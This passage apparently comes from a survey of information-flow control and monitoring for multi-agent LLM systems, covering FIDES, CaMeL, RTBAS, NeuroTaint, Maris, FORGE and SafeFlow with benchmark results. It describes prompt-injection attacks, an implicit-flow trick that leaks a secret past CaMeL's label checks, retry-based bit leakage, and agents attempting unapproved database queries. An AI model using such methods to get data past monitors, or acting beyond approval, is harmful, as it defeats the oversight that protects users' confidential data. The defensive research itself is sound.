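An agent framework is the software that runs the agents, carries their messages and manages any state they share. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested how much the framework matters by running the 485 scenarios they took from AgentLeak on eight frameworks. They kept the model (Qwen3-32B), prompts and tools the same, but each framework coordinated agents in its own way, such as through handoffs or group chat. They ran each scenario twice on each framework, with different protected values, for 7,760 runs in all.

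| Framework | Unauthorised disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| AutoGen | 43.4% |
| LangChain | 25.5% |
| LangGraph | 23.7% |
| CrewAI | 21.0% |
| Semantic Kernel | 0.7% |
| LlamaIndex | 0.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.5% |
| Google ADK | 0.3% |

The rates appear to be shares of the roughly 215,000 recorded channel events, not of scenarios, so they aren't comparable with the AgentLeak rates. The gap between the two groups is about thirtyfold. It persisted when Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated the test with more randomness in the model's output, and no framework's rate changed by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Agents sometimes invent or garble a value instead of repeating it, but the gap remained when only exact copies were counted.

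The cause of the gap is unclear. Ogundoyin and Ikram partly explain a different result, the contrast between AutoGen and LangGraph in a seven-agent hierarchy. In AutoGen, the protected value reached an unauthorised newcomer in 34.0% of runs when one was in direct contact with the agent that first had the value, but in only 2.8% when other agents had to relay it. In LangGraph, the rates were 55.9% and 60.3%. Their explanation is that AutoGen's agents have to repeat a detail in each new message and often lose it, while LangGraph preserves it in a shared state that later agents can read.

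Both of these frameworks are in the high group, so this can't explain why the other four leak so little. Perhaps those four pass on less background by default, but the experiment doesn't isolate this. It also measures leakage and the accuracy of the values but not whether the agents completed their tasks, so a framework could score well by passing on too little for the next agent to do its work.

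El Yagoubi and colleagues tested four frameworks, found similar rates of internal leakage, and concluded that the leakage is systemic. Two of the four, LangChain and CrewAI, are also in Ogundoyin and Ikram's high group, so the rates may be similar because of which frameworks El Yagoubi and colleagues chose.

The layout of the team also affects how far a value spreads, though it barely changed whether a value leaked in Ogundoyin and Ikram's scenarios. The share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 61% and 63% across their layouts. But the share in which the value reached an agent that the larger layout had added rose from zero with two agents, where none had been added, to about 50% in the seven-agent hierarchy.

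These results weaken the case for relying on each agent's judgement, because the same model with the same prompts leaked very different amounts depending on the software around it. They also suggest a developer could prevent many leaks without labels, by choosing or configuring a framework so that agents pass on less information. Such a change would not have stopped the Titan email, however, because the codename was in the one log entry that marketing had a reason to receive.

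## How a label passes through a language model

Suppose the Titan log entry reaches the marketing agent with its label attached. The agent then writes an email, and some component has to determine the email's label.

In an ordinary program, a taint tracker uses the instructions to determine which data affects each result. When the program runs c := a + b, the tracker joins the labels of a and b, gives the joined label to c, and can ignore every other variable in memory. A language model has no such instructions to read. It computes each word from its whole context, so any earlier message, document or tool result may have influenced any part of the output, and the output doesn't show which ones did.

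### Labels that disappear with the wording

One shortcut is to search the output for traces of the restricted text, but models rewrite what they read. Wu and Gong use the term *semantic laundering* for the loss of restrictions when a model summarises, paraphrases or translates a text. In symbols, let T(t) be the set of restrictions on a text t, and φ(t) a model's rewriting of it. Laundering occurs when T(φ(t)) is a proper subset of T(t). Their example is a note that a model rewrites twice:

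1. "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication"
2. "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project"
3. "Improved login security"

A filter that looks for the word "Titan" stops only the original note.

Wu and Gong therefore base a text's restrictions on its sources instead of its wording. The final sentence still derives from R&D's record, so it keeps R&D's restriction, and a text derived from several sources gets the restrictions of all of them. They prove that a label computed this way may be too strict but never too lax. The proof assumes that the system can identify which sources went into a text, which is difficult when a model wrote it.

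Researchers have proposed several ways to choose the label. A variation on a task from Costa and colleagues shows how these methods differ. Alex asks an agent to summarise what the three latest emails say about the office move and send the summary to Marco.

| Email | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Priya previews the quarterly sales | Alex, Priya |
| Priya gives the date of the move and copies Marco | Alex, Priya, Marco |
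| Marco asks about desks in the new office | Alex, Marco |

Anyone can email Alex, so the text of all three emails is untrusted, while Alex's request is trusted. A good summary needs nothing from the sales email, and Marco is allowed to read the other two, so sending him the summary would be fine.

### Joining everything in the context

The cautious answer is to assume that everything in the context influenced the output. Costa and colleagues build this into a basic planner, the software that decides at each turn whether to query the model, run a tool or finish. It keeps one label for the whole conversation, joins the label of each new message to it, and gives the result to everything the model produces. After the agent has read the emails, that label is

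{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, untrusted.

The summary, the decision to send it, and Marco's address all get this label, even though the address came from Alex's request. A confidentiality rule blocks the message because Marco is not a permitted reader. An integrity rule also blocks it, because an attacker could have used one of the emails to plant the instruction to send it.

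If the labels at the sources are right, this method allows only implicit leaks, through the agent's choices. Its other mistakes are needless blocks, and it makes many of them. Costa and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the AgentDojo benchmark. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and Slack) and 36 prompt-injection attacks. The policy checks reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero. But even in tests without attacks, they cut the average share of tasks completed across the four settings from 84% to 42%.

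### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Those tasks fail because one untrusted email taints everything the agent does afterwards. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the *Dual LLM pattern* to avoid this by splitting the work between two models. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes them as a privileged model, which plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model, which reads that data and returns values but cannot call tools. The privileged model refers to those values by variable name, without reading them.

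CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, adds generated code to this pattern. The privileged model writes a program for the user's request, and an interpreter runs it and tracks labels through its variables. Between model calls, data moves through instructions that the interpreter can read, so this part of the problem is ordinary information-flow tracking.

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, hides data in variables only if the data would otherwise make the label of the planner's context stricter. It handles Alex's request as follows.

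1. The planner adds the request to the conversation history, whose label is trusted and open to all readers.
2. The model asks to read the emails. This call gets the label of the history that produced it.
3. FIDES compares the labels of the call and its arguments with the policy. The policy permits reading emails, so the tool runs.
4. FIDES labels each field of the result. Fields whose labels are no stricter than the history's go into the history. It stores each of the others, including the text of the emails, in a new variable, and puts only the variable's name into the history. The history's own label stays the same.
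5. The model asks an isolated model to summarise what those variables say about the office move. The answer goes into another variable, whose label is the join of the context's label and the labels of all the variables in the query.
6. The model asks to send that variable to Marco. FIDES replaces the variable's name with its contents and checks the labels of the call and of each argument again.

By the last step, the call and Marco's address are trusted because the planner produced them without reading an email. The summary still has the label {Alex}, untrusted. A policy that requires only a trusted decision and a trusted recipient allows the message, but one that also checks the readers blocks it, as it did with the basic planner.

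FIDES therefore does more to protect the agent's decisions than to refine the label on what it writes. An instruction hidden in an email can't make the planner send a message or change the recipient, but it could still spoil the summary, for instance by making the isolated model return an empty one. Hiding a confidential document from the planner also keeps it from tainting later, unrelated messages. But the isolated model mixes its inputs like any other model, so its output must carry the join of all their labels.

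For some tasks, such as creating a calendar event if someone has asked for a meeting, the planner must learn what an email contains. The planner can open the variable, but this adds the variable's label to the history. FIDES also lets it ask the isolated model for a yes or no answer and open only that answer. The answer's label records its type, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text. An attacker who controls the answer controls only one bit. This is a limited form of declassification. Costa and colleagues did not include these constrained answers in their experiments.

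The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed without attacks.

| Planner | Policy checks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with the join over the whole context | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

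With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner on average, and 16 points more with o1, a reasoning model that made better use of the variables. The basic planner did better only in travel, where the policy allows many tools to run in an untrusted context. Much of FIDES's loss in task completion comes from the variables, since GPT-4o often confused their names.

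No attack succeeded against FIDES with the checks on, partly because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that any attack used. The experiment shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it does not measure how often developers would mislabel a field. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and acting on what it read.

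A mistake by the planner in FIDES usually causes a needless block. In one Slack task, the planner fetched a list of channels it didn't need, which tainted the context and prevented the next step. A leak requires a wrong label at the source, a policy that is too loose, or an implicit flow.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks without its policy checks and 37.5% with them. They were comparing CaMeL with their own system, and with so few tasks the margins of error exceed 20 points either way. Still, the drop suggests that enforcing policies reduces task completion even in a system that uses generated code.

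### Dropping the labels of inputs that made no difference

The basic planner and FIDES both count the sales email as an input, so neither gives the summary a label that lets Marco read it. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes propagating only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. As Costa and colleagues describe the method, it identifies a subset of the inputs that accounts for the model's response, then regenerates the response from that subset alone. The new response gets the join of the labels in the subset.

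For Alex's request, a summary generated without the sales email should be about as good as the original. Its label is

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, untrusted.

Marco may now read the summary. An integrity rule could still block the message, because the agent decided to send it after reading untrusted emails. Variables solve that problem, and Costa and colleagues note that their framework could support permissive propagation.

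The looser label is safe because the response is generated again without the dropped inputs. If the software relabelled the existing summary on a guess that the sales email had no influence, a wrong guess could leak the sales figures. With a new summary, wrongly dropping an email makes the text worse, and keeping an unneeded one causes a needless block. A small leak remains possible, because the choice of which inputs to drop depends on what they contain.

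This method requires extra calls to the model. According to *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a naive version may have to try every subset of the inputs, and the optimised version makes 16 to 64 additional calls for a typical lattice with four to six levels. Zhong and colleagues offer a competing method, so they have a reason to stress the extra calls.

Siddiqui and colleagues implemented two variants. One retrieves documents into the prompt, and the other uses a language model that looks up similar stored examples. In more than 85% of cases in an agent setting, their method improved on a baseline that uses introspection to predict the output's label. This figure does not measure how often the method's label was correct.

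### Redacting first and asking the user when in doubt

RTBAS tries to get the same benefit with far fewer calls, by choosing the relevant inputs before the model writes anything.

1. A screener reads the history, which consists of separately labelled regions, and picks those that matter for the next step.
2. The software joins the labels of the chosen regions. The result is a ceiling for the next step.
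3. It redacts every region whose label the ceiling doesn't cover.
4. The model produces its next tool call from what is left, and the call gets the ceiling as its label.
5. If the policy forbids a call with that label, the software asks the user to confirm it.

The screener can be a second language model acting as a judge. Zhong and colleagues also built one from attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affected the output. This version needs a draft of the main model's response to compute the scores, so the main model runs twice.

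From Alex's emails, a good screener picks the two about the move. The ceiling is {Alex, Marco}, untrusted, and the software redacts the sales email. If the policy requires trusted data for sending messages, Alex has to confirm.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a mistake by the screener cannot compromise security. If the screener wrongly includes the sales email, the ceiling becomes {Alex} and the software asks Alex an unnecessary question. If it wrongly leaves out Marco's email, the software redacts that email and the summary lacks his question about desks. The argument holds even if an attacker fools the screener, because the model never reads a region above the ceiling.

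The argument has two limits. The screener reads everything, so its choice of what to redact can reveal something about the redacted text. The safeguard also depends on the user, who is asked whether to allow a call that the policy forbids. Zhong and colleagues criticise systems that ask about every tool call, because tired users approve requests without reading them. By the same reasoning, each needless question makes the user slightly more likely to approve a real leak.

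Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, refusing every call that needed confirmation. Across 629 test cases, it stopped every attack that violated the policy. The policy didn't cover one injection, because it was in text the user had written, which counted as trusted. Under attack, RTBAS completed almost as many tasks as an undefended agent, with a loss of less than 1% for the judge and 3% for the attention-based screener. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%. Completion rates were much lower on the Slack tasks, at 22% and 33%, because many of those tasks involve acting on text from untrusted websites. The results for the attention-based screener may overstate its performance, since the researchers trained it on 40 AgentDojo cases.

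They also wrote 37 cases about accidental leaks of private data in shopping, payments and flight booking. The table converts their rates into numbers of cases.

| Method | Needless questions | Missing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Redact all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 |
| Ask about every tool call | 11 | 0 |
| RTBAS with the judge | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS with attention scores | 6 | 4 |

*RTBAS* states the definitions of its two error rates the wrong way round, but its discussion of the results makes the intended meaning clear. Failing to ask a question doesn't necessarily leak data. The method that redacts all private data can't leak any of it, but it failed to ask 19 questions that it should have asked, because it went ahead without data that the task needed.

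On the banking tasks, RTBAS with the judge took 9.7 seconds on average and cost about twice as much as an undefended agent, which took 4.4 seconds.

### Leaks through the agent's choices

Existing methods mainly track explicit flows. Costa and colleagues guarantee only explicit secrecy, so a secret can still leak through the agent's choice of steps.

Garby and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit such an implicit flow in CaMeL. Suppose an attacker injects text to find out whether a customer's balance is above some threshold. If the program sends an email only when the balance is high, CaMeL blocks the email because the condition reads the balance. But the program can get around this check by using two variables, *tmp* and *rich*.

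1. Both variables start out true and public.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets *tmp* to false.
3. If *tmp* is still true, the program sets *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, the program sends the email.

When the balance is high, *tmp* becomes false and secret, so the program skips the assignment to *rich*. CaMeL changes a variable's label only when an assignment runs, so *rich* stays true and public, and the email goes out. When the balance is low, *rich* becomes false and no email goes out. The recipient therefore learns whether the balance is high, even though every label check passed. Denning described a similar leak, through an assignment that doesn't run, long before language models existed.

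Garby and colleagues found another leak in the code around CaMeL's interpreter. When the policy stops a program, an ordinary loop that doesn't track labels tries again. Whether the policy stopped the program can reveal one bit about a secret. By repeating this, an attacker could extract the whole secret.

Their alternative is the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Its basic operations include prompting a model, copying a conversation and clearing it, and every value has a label. The interpreter also labels the current point in the program, according to the data that decided how the program got there. If a condition depends on a secret, the interpreter stops the program before code under that condition can change a public conversation. This rule would stop the program above at step 2 when the balance is high, before it could send the email.

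They prove a property called *noninterference* for every program in the language, including programs that run code written by a model. Take two starting situations that differ only in data that an observer may not see. A model's output is random, so the theorem compares the probability distributions μ and ν of the results that the observer can see. If both programs always finish, the distributions are identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance Δ between them has the bound

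Δ(μ, ν) ≤ ½ [div(μ) + div(ν)],

where div is the probability that the program doesn't finish. This covers the agent's choices as well as its text, which explicit secrecy does not. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

A program that the interpreter stops counts as one that doesn't finish, so a single run can still reveal a little information. Garby and colleagues therefore put the retry loop inside the language, where labels persist between attempts. The theorem also assumes correct labels on the data that tools return.

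Costa and colleagues accepted implicit flows because they expected full tracking to rule out most useful tasks. Garby and colleagues offer some evidence against this. Their agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, about as many as CaMeL completed without its policy checks. Attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models.

However, Randori achieves this partly by letting the agent's code mark selected untrusted data as trusted. Without that option, the completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5. A second theorem shows that such relabelling can't expose secrets, but it can let an attacker's text influence an action. Garby and colleagues have tested only the banking tasks, which contain less of the untrusted web content that hurt RTBAS's results on the Slack tasks. For confidentiality, a mistake in this system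 usually stops a program unnecessarily, though the stop itself can leak a small amount of information.

### Reconstructing flows from the logs

An auditor can also work backward from each sink to find which sources influenced it, instead of carrying labels forward. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which does this with the logs of completed runs. It builds a graph of what the agent read, stored, retrieved and sent. When the agent saves text to long-term memory, NeuroTaint saves the label with the text, so it can connect a document from Monday to a report from Thursday.

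For each sink, NeuroTaint first checks whether what the agent sent contains content from the source. It looks for a unique marker that it inserted into the source text, then for overlapping wording. Next, it compares meanings using numerical representations of the texts, first for the whole source and then for a few sentences at a time. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call with neutral text in place of the source. This last check is meant to catch implicit flows, such as a poisoned search result that makes an agent send its findings to a different address.

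Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. In half the scenarios, data from the source should reach or influence the sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The audit added about 0.25 seconds per run.

The comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES protects an agent. Cai and colleagues scored it as a detector that treats a path from source to sink as evidence of a flow, but FIDES is a planner that hides data and blocks calls. It flagged 108 of the 200 real flows and 106 of the 200 harmless scenarios, which is close to guessing. It flagged nothing on four frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. A tracker that joins labels over the whole context would flag almost every run in which a source comes before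 a sink in the same session, so many of the misses probably come from how Cai and colleagues connected FIDES to the frameworks.

NeuroTaint's own score may be too high. Cai and colleagues require a similarity of 0.60 in ordinary comparisons of meaning but 0.95 under "safe-control policies". If those policies apply to the benchmark's harmless scenarios, the higher threshold reduces false alarms in the cases meant to measure them.

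NeuroTaint detects leaks after the event, so even a correct detection comes too late to stop the message. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time but blocks nothing, while a miss leaves a leak unnoticed. In 10 of its 13 misses, repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory had weakened the resemblance to the source, so semantic laundering sometimes defeated this method too.

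## One monitor that records every agent's flows

A monitor can stop the Titan email before it is sent because it reads events while the agents are working, whereas an audit reads the same events later in finished logs. Several research groups have built such monitors as one component in the software that delivers messages and runs tools for all the agents. Every exchange that uses this software passes through the component, but data that travels another way does not.

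The designs differ mainly in what they record about past events, which determines which rules a policy writer can express and how far a rule can track a piece of data.

### A rule for each message

*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of the same name built into the agent frameworks AG2 and LangGraph. The paper's main example is HospitalGPT, a system that finds patients who need a screening test and texts them. A supervisor agent assigns the work, an epidemiologist agent chooses criteria such as an age range, a data analyst agent searches the patient database, and an outreach agent writes to the patients. In AG2's group chat, every message goes to every member, so the supervisor and the epidemiologist receive names and phone numbers that only the outreach agent needs.

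With Maris in place, a patient query result takes the following route.

1. The data analyst's model has to write the result in a fixed format with named fields, such as a patient ID, a first name and a phone number. If the message doesn't fit the format, Maris returns an error and the model tries again.
2. The monitor intercepts the message before delivery and translates it into logical predicates, one for each combination of recipient and patient. One of them is *send_patient_query_result(data_analyst, epidemiologist, id, name, phone)*.
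3. The monitor runs MonPoly, a program that checks events against rules, on each predicate. If a rule refers to the past, MonPoly also gets the log of earlier events.
4. A rule forbids patient query results whose recipient is the epidemiologist, so the monitor stops that copy or masks the patient's details. The outreach agent's copy breaks no rule and arrives complete.

Cui and colleagues say in one place that the epidemiologist's copy is blocked and in another that it is masked. A policy can specify blocking, masking, or only a warning.

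The rules are in metric first-order temporal logic, which adds operators about past events and time limits to ordinary logic. For example, HospitalGPT should not contact patients on the basis of old data, because they may have opted out since. In shortened form, the rule is

send_outreach(…) IMPLIES ONCE[0, 3600] get_patients(…).

The rule allows an outreach message only if a patient query occurred within the last 3,600 seconds. This is too loose for its purpose because the rule doesn't link the patients in the message to those in the query. Even a query about a different disease would satisfy it.

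A rule can also be too strict. In a supply-chain system, an agent may read a supplier's data only if the supplier has consented and has never revoked that consent. If the supplier revokes consent and later renews it, the rule still permanently blocks the agent from reading the data. Such mistakes are easy to make in an unfamiliar notation, so Cui and colleagues had GPT-4o write two of the HospitalGPT rules from plain English, ten times each. All 20 versions caught the violations, but one also blocked a legitimate workflow because it was missing a pair of quotation marks.

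The predicates record who sent which kind of message to whom, but not where the contents came from. If the outreach agent later sends the epidemiologist a progress report that names a patient, the rule about query results doesn't apply, because the report is a different kind of message. Fixed formats make such leaks less likely, but they can still happen through any free-text field.

In the Titan case, it would have been enough for Maris to mask project names in log entries sent to marketing. If marketing needed the names for internal work, a rule could instead forbid an agent that has received a restricted entry from emailing customers. But if a third agent summarised the entry and passed on the summary, that route would need another rule. The operators that Cui and colleagues list cannot express a single rule that covers routes of every length.

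### Following data through a graph

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) solve this problem with FORGE, a monitor that records dependencies between events. The paper first appeared in February 2026 as *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*. FORGE keeps a graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results. An arrow from one event to another means the earlier event may have influenced the later one.

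When a model writes a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the model's history. When an agent sends something to another agent, the path continues into the recipient's history. For the Titan email, the path runs from R&D's log entry to marketing's history, then to the draft, and then to the tool call that would send it. A graph also suits agents that work at the same time, because adjacent events in a log may be unrelated.

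Policies are in Datalog, a language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. Palumbo and colleagues give an example for OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistants. They divided one assistant into four agents, which serve its owner, the owner's manager, the project team and an outside client. The client asks about an unreleased product. The client's agent passes the question to the projects agent, whose answer may go back only if a vice president has approved. In simplified notation, the rule is:

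```
1  Deny(a) :-
2      Deliver(a, "projects", "client"),
3      not Approved(a).
4  Approved(e) :- VPApproval(e).
5  Approved(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Approved(d).
```

- Line 1 tells FORGE to block an action *a* if the conditions on lines 2 and 3 both hold. The symbol ":-" means "if".
- Line 2 holds if *a* delivers an answer from the projects agent to the client's agent.
- Line 3 holds if FORGE cannot derive that *a* has approval. Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so FORGE blocks the answer if the vice president never replies.
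- Line 4 gives approval to the event in which the approval tool returned the vice president's consent.
- Line 5 gives approval to any event *e* that depends on an event *d* that already has it. Because the rule applies to its own results, it follows the approval through any number of messages, tool calls and agents.

Palumbo and colleagues describe the check on lines 4 and 5 in words, and the code here spells it out.

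The same kind of rule can track secrecy. R&D's log entry would start as restricted, every event that depends on it would become restricted, and FORGE would deny any restricted email to a customer. This would stop the Titan email no matter how many agents had reworded the entry. It would also stop every later customer email that the marketing agent wrote with the entry in its history, because the label is again a join over the whole context, which now extends across agents.

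Palumbo and colleagues call surplus arrows conservative because they may cause more blocking. That is true of the secrecy rule, but under the approval rule a surplus arrow can make an unrelated approval count. If the projects agent's history contains the vice president's approval for a different product, the agent's next answer depends on that approval, along with everything else in the history. Line 5 therefore treats the answer as approved, and FORGE delivers it. A safer rule would also check what the approval was for. In another of their systems, Palumbo and colleagues instead accept an approval only within the agent session that obtained it.

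When an agent attempts an action, FORGE suspends it and waits until the graph contains everything the action depends on. It then adds the verified identity of the user and evaluates the rules. If any rule denies the action, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. The agent gets an explanation and can try again in a permitted way. FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and the recorded facts are correct. The first condition is Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor.

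When a policy depends on the meaning of a text, a Datalog rule can call a language model. In one example, a manager's agent asks a personal agent whether its owner is free this week. The personal agent's first answer mentions doctor's appointments, a dinner with parents and stress about a failed pitch. A language model classifies the answer as giving reasons as well as times, so FORGE blocks it. The personal agent then has to rewrite the answer without access to its notes, and the new version gives only the times. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of check can miss a cleverly worded reason, but they don't measure how often.

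### Labels inferred by a model

FORGE needs someone to specify at the start which data is restricted. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a threat for which such labels may not exist. A user makes a harmful request, and the system's planner divides it into parts that look harmless. For instance, one agent reads a configuration file, another extracts an access token from it, and a third emails the token to an outsider.

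SafeFlow uses a language model to infer which risks a request involves. Of its seven default labels, two mark sensitive data and credentials, four mark dangerous actions such as external messages and destructive writes, and one marks attempts to override the system's instructions. SafeFlow holds back irreversible actions until it has examined the whole workflow.

| Step | How SafeFlow performs it |
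|---|---|
| Label the risks in the user's request | Language model, with keyword patterns and tool descriptions |
| Divide the request into subtasks | Language model |
| Build the graph, copy labels along it and mark dangerous actions | Fixed rules |
| Summarise the evidence for each subtask from messages and tool records | Language model |
| Hold back irreversible actions and combine the results | Fixed rules |
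| Look for forbidden paths, then release or discard the held actions | Fixed rules |

The fixed steps always give the same verdict for the same inputs, but those inputs come partly from the language model, so two runs of one request can end differently. The model cannot remove a label or authorise a release, so an attacker can't manipulate it into directly approving an action. But if the model misses a risk, the rules may detect no forbidden path and let the action proceed.

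This matters for accidental leaks, because a request to inform customers about improvements doesn't suggest that anything is secret. If R&D's log entry has no label, SafeFlow's model has to guess that "Titan" is confidential, because it is missing the same information the marketing agent was.

### What the tests show about security

Cui and colleagues tested Maris on HospitalGPT, the supply-chain system and a travel-booking system, with 20 tasks each and GPT-4o-mini as the model. Without Maris, a compromised epidemiologist agent obtained patient data in 80% of tasks just by reading the group chat, and in 75% when it also injected requests for the data. A compromised hotel agent in the travel system saw passport details and other flight data in every task. With Maris, all these rates fell to zero and the agents still completed every task. However, the policies forbade exactly the deliveries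 that counted as violations, so the test shows that the interception works but doesn't measure how many leaks a policy writer would fail to foresee.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE more widely.

| Test | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document with planted instructions, 5 trials | Trials that leaked top-secret data | 5 | 0 |
| Drug-safety research by five agents, 15 trials | Unauthorised database queries | 40 | 0 |
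| Airline customer service | Tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer service | Tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| AgentDojo with attacks | Attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo without attacks | Tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

In the drug-safety test, agents needed approval before they queried a US government database of drug labels. With FORGE running, they again attempted 40 queries without approval. FORGE blocked these and returned instructions for getting approval and retrying. The agents reached the right conclusion in all 15 trials, as they had without FORGE. The airline result has a similar explanation, since an agent can correct itself after FORGE blocks it from cancelling a non-refundable booking. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE.

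Both sides of the AgentDojo comparison include a simple prompt defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. FORGE's policy for AgentDojo checks the origin of individual arguments, so an agent may, for example, send money to an account the user named even after reading an untrusted web page. Palumbo and colleagues also ran FIDES's rules inside FORGE. These stopped about as many attacks but let the agent complete only 33.2% of tasks. Their version appears to leave out the variables that FIDES uses to hide untrusted text from the planner, which may be why its result is well below the average of about 50% that Costa and colleagues reported for the full system.

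None of these tests measures how well FORGE stops a secret that passes from one agent to another. The planted document, the customer-service tasks and AgentDojo each involve one working agent. The drug-safety system has five, but its rule concerns an approval that must not carry over between sessions. The rules for OpenClaw, which do span several agents, appear only as worked examples. In Palumbo and colleagues' comparison, tracking across agents is one of FORGE's main advantages over earlier monitors, but they report no error rate for it.

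Dai and colleagues compared SafeFlow with an undefended system and three other defences by running 440 harmful workflows from four benchmarks and counting the attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed, by benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 94–97% |
| AutoDefense | 45.7% | 78–83% |
| AegisLLM | 30.0% | 84–88% |
| GuardAgent | 27.5% | 84–89% |
| SafeFlow | 12.7% | 89–92% |

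This comparison doesn't separate the effect of SafeFlow's method from the effect of the information it reads. SafeFlow reads the planner's output, the messages between agents, the tool records and earlier decisions, while the three other defences read only the prompt and the pending action. Dai and colleagues argue that SafeFlow had no privileged inputs, because the same records were available to every defence. But the other defences didn't read those records, so the table can't show whether SafeFlow's graph and rules work better than a guard model that reads the same inputs.

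The other experiments conflict on whether most of SafeFlow's lead over GuardAgent comes from seeing more evidence. When the model that summarises each subtask was restricted to local evidence, 25.4% of attacks succeeded, which is close to GuardAgent's rate and suggests that it does. If so, the lead should shrink when the danger is already visible in one place, but it barely does. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the lead is about 14 percentage points in those cases and about 16 when the evidence is spread across agents. That breakdown may contain errors, though, since it gives AegisLLM rates well above its overall figures. Giving GuardAgent the full record would be a better test.

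An audit gives more direct support for a wider view. Of 86 harmful workflows that looked acceptable when inspected locally, SafeFlow blocked 68.

SafeFlow is also less reliable when attackers disguise their requests. The most effective of four standard jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) raised the share of successful attacks to 32.3%, compared with 85.5% for the undefended system in the same test. Instructions aimed at SafeFlow's own model raised the rate less, from 12.7% to at most 15.4%.

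### What the monitors cost in time

Most of the delay with FORGE and SafeFlow comes from extra work by language models, because a blocked agent has to try again or the monitor itself uses a model. With Maris, most of it comes from checking messages against the rules.

| Monitor | Setting | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Maris | Average over three agent systems | 1.13 seconds per query |
| FORGE | Airline customer service | 3.6 seconds per task, about 5% |
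| FORGE | Drug-safety research | 7.9 seconds per trial, about 13% |
| FORGE | Document with planted instructions | 2.3 to 5.8 seconds per scenario, depending on the policy |
| SafeFlow | Harmful workflows | 8.8 seconds and 3.7 model calls per workflow |

FORGE took a median of 0.72 milliseconds to make each decision, measured from the agent's side, with 32 agents running at once. The delays in the table are longer mainly because agents continue working after a denial. For the drug-safety test, the paper's summary gives an increase of about 20%, but its detailed figures show an increase from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, which is 13%.

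The delay Maris adds depends on how much the agents communicate, because it checks each recipient separately. The supply-chain system needed 3 checks per query, which took 45 milliseconds in total. The travel system needed 61, which took about 2.1 seconds. Checking took an average of 810 milliseconds per query across the three systems, although the figure in the paper's text is 946. The rest of the added delay comes mostly from the longer prompts used to instruct agents how to format their messages. Cui and colleagues chose queries that triggered no violations, so their figures exclude the time needed to recover from a block.

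SafeFlow's delay is hard to judge because Dai and colleagues report it only for harmful workflows. The workflows that SafeFlow released, which were attacks it had missed, took 4.3 extra seconds. The delay users would notice is the one on ordinary tasks, which could be longer or shorter.

### Labels supplied by tools

Microsoft describes a design in which tools supply the labels and the orchestrator carries them. The orchestrator here is the ordinary software that runs an agent's loop of model queries and tool calls, not an agent that directs others. The labels travel in metadata fields of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

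1. A tool returns its result with a label. The server for GitHub, a site that hosts program code, labels content from private repositories as private and trusted, and content from public ones as public and untrusted.
2. The orchestrator joins this label to the label of the agent's context.
3. When the model requests another tool call, the orchestrator attaches the context's label. Individual arguments can have labels of their own.
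4. A policy engine checks the labels before the call runs. It allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The policies are written in Rego, an existing language for access rules. Microsoft's example is a policy for messages sent to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program. The policy allows a message if the agent produced the call in a trusted context. Otherwise, the policy engine looks up the channel's current members and allows the message if all of them may read the content. If some may not, it asks the user whether to send the message and lists the people who would gain access. The lookup is useful because someone may have joined the channel since the agent last used it.

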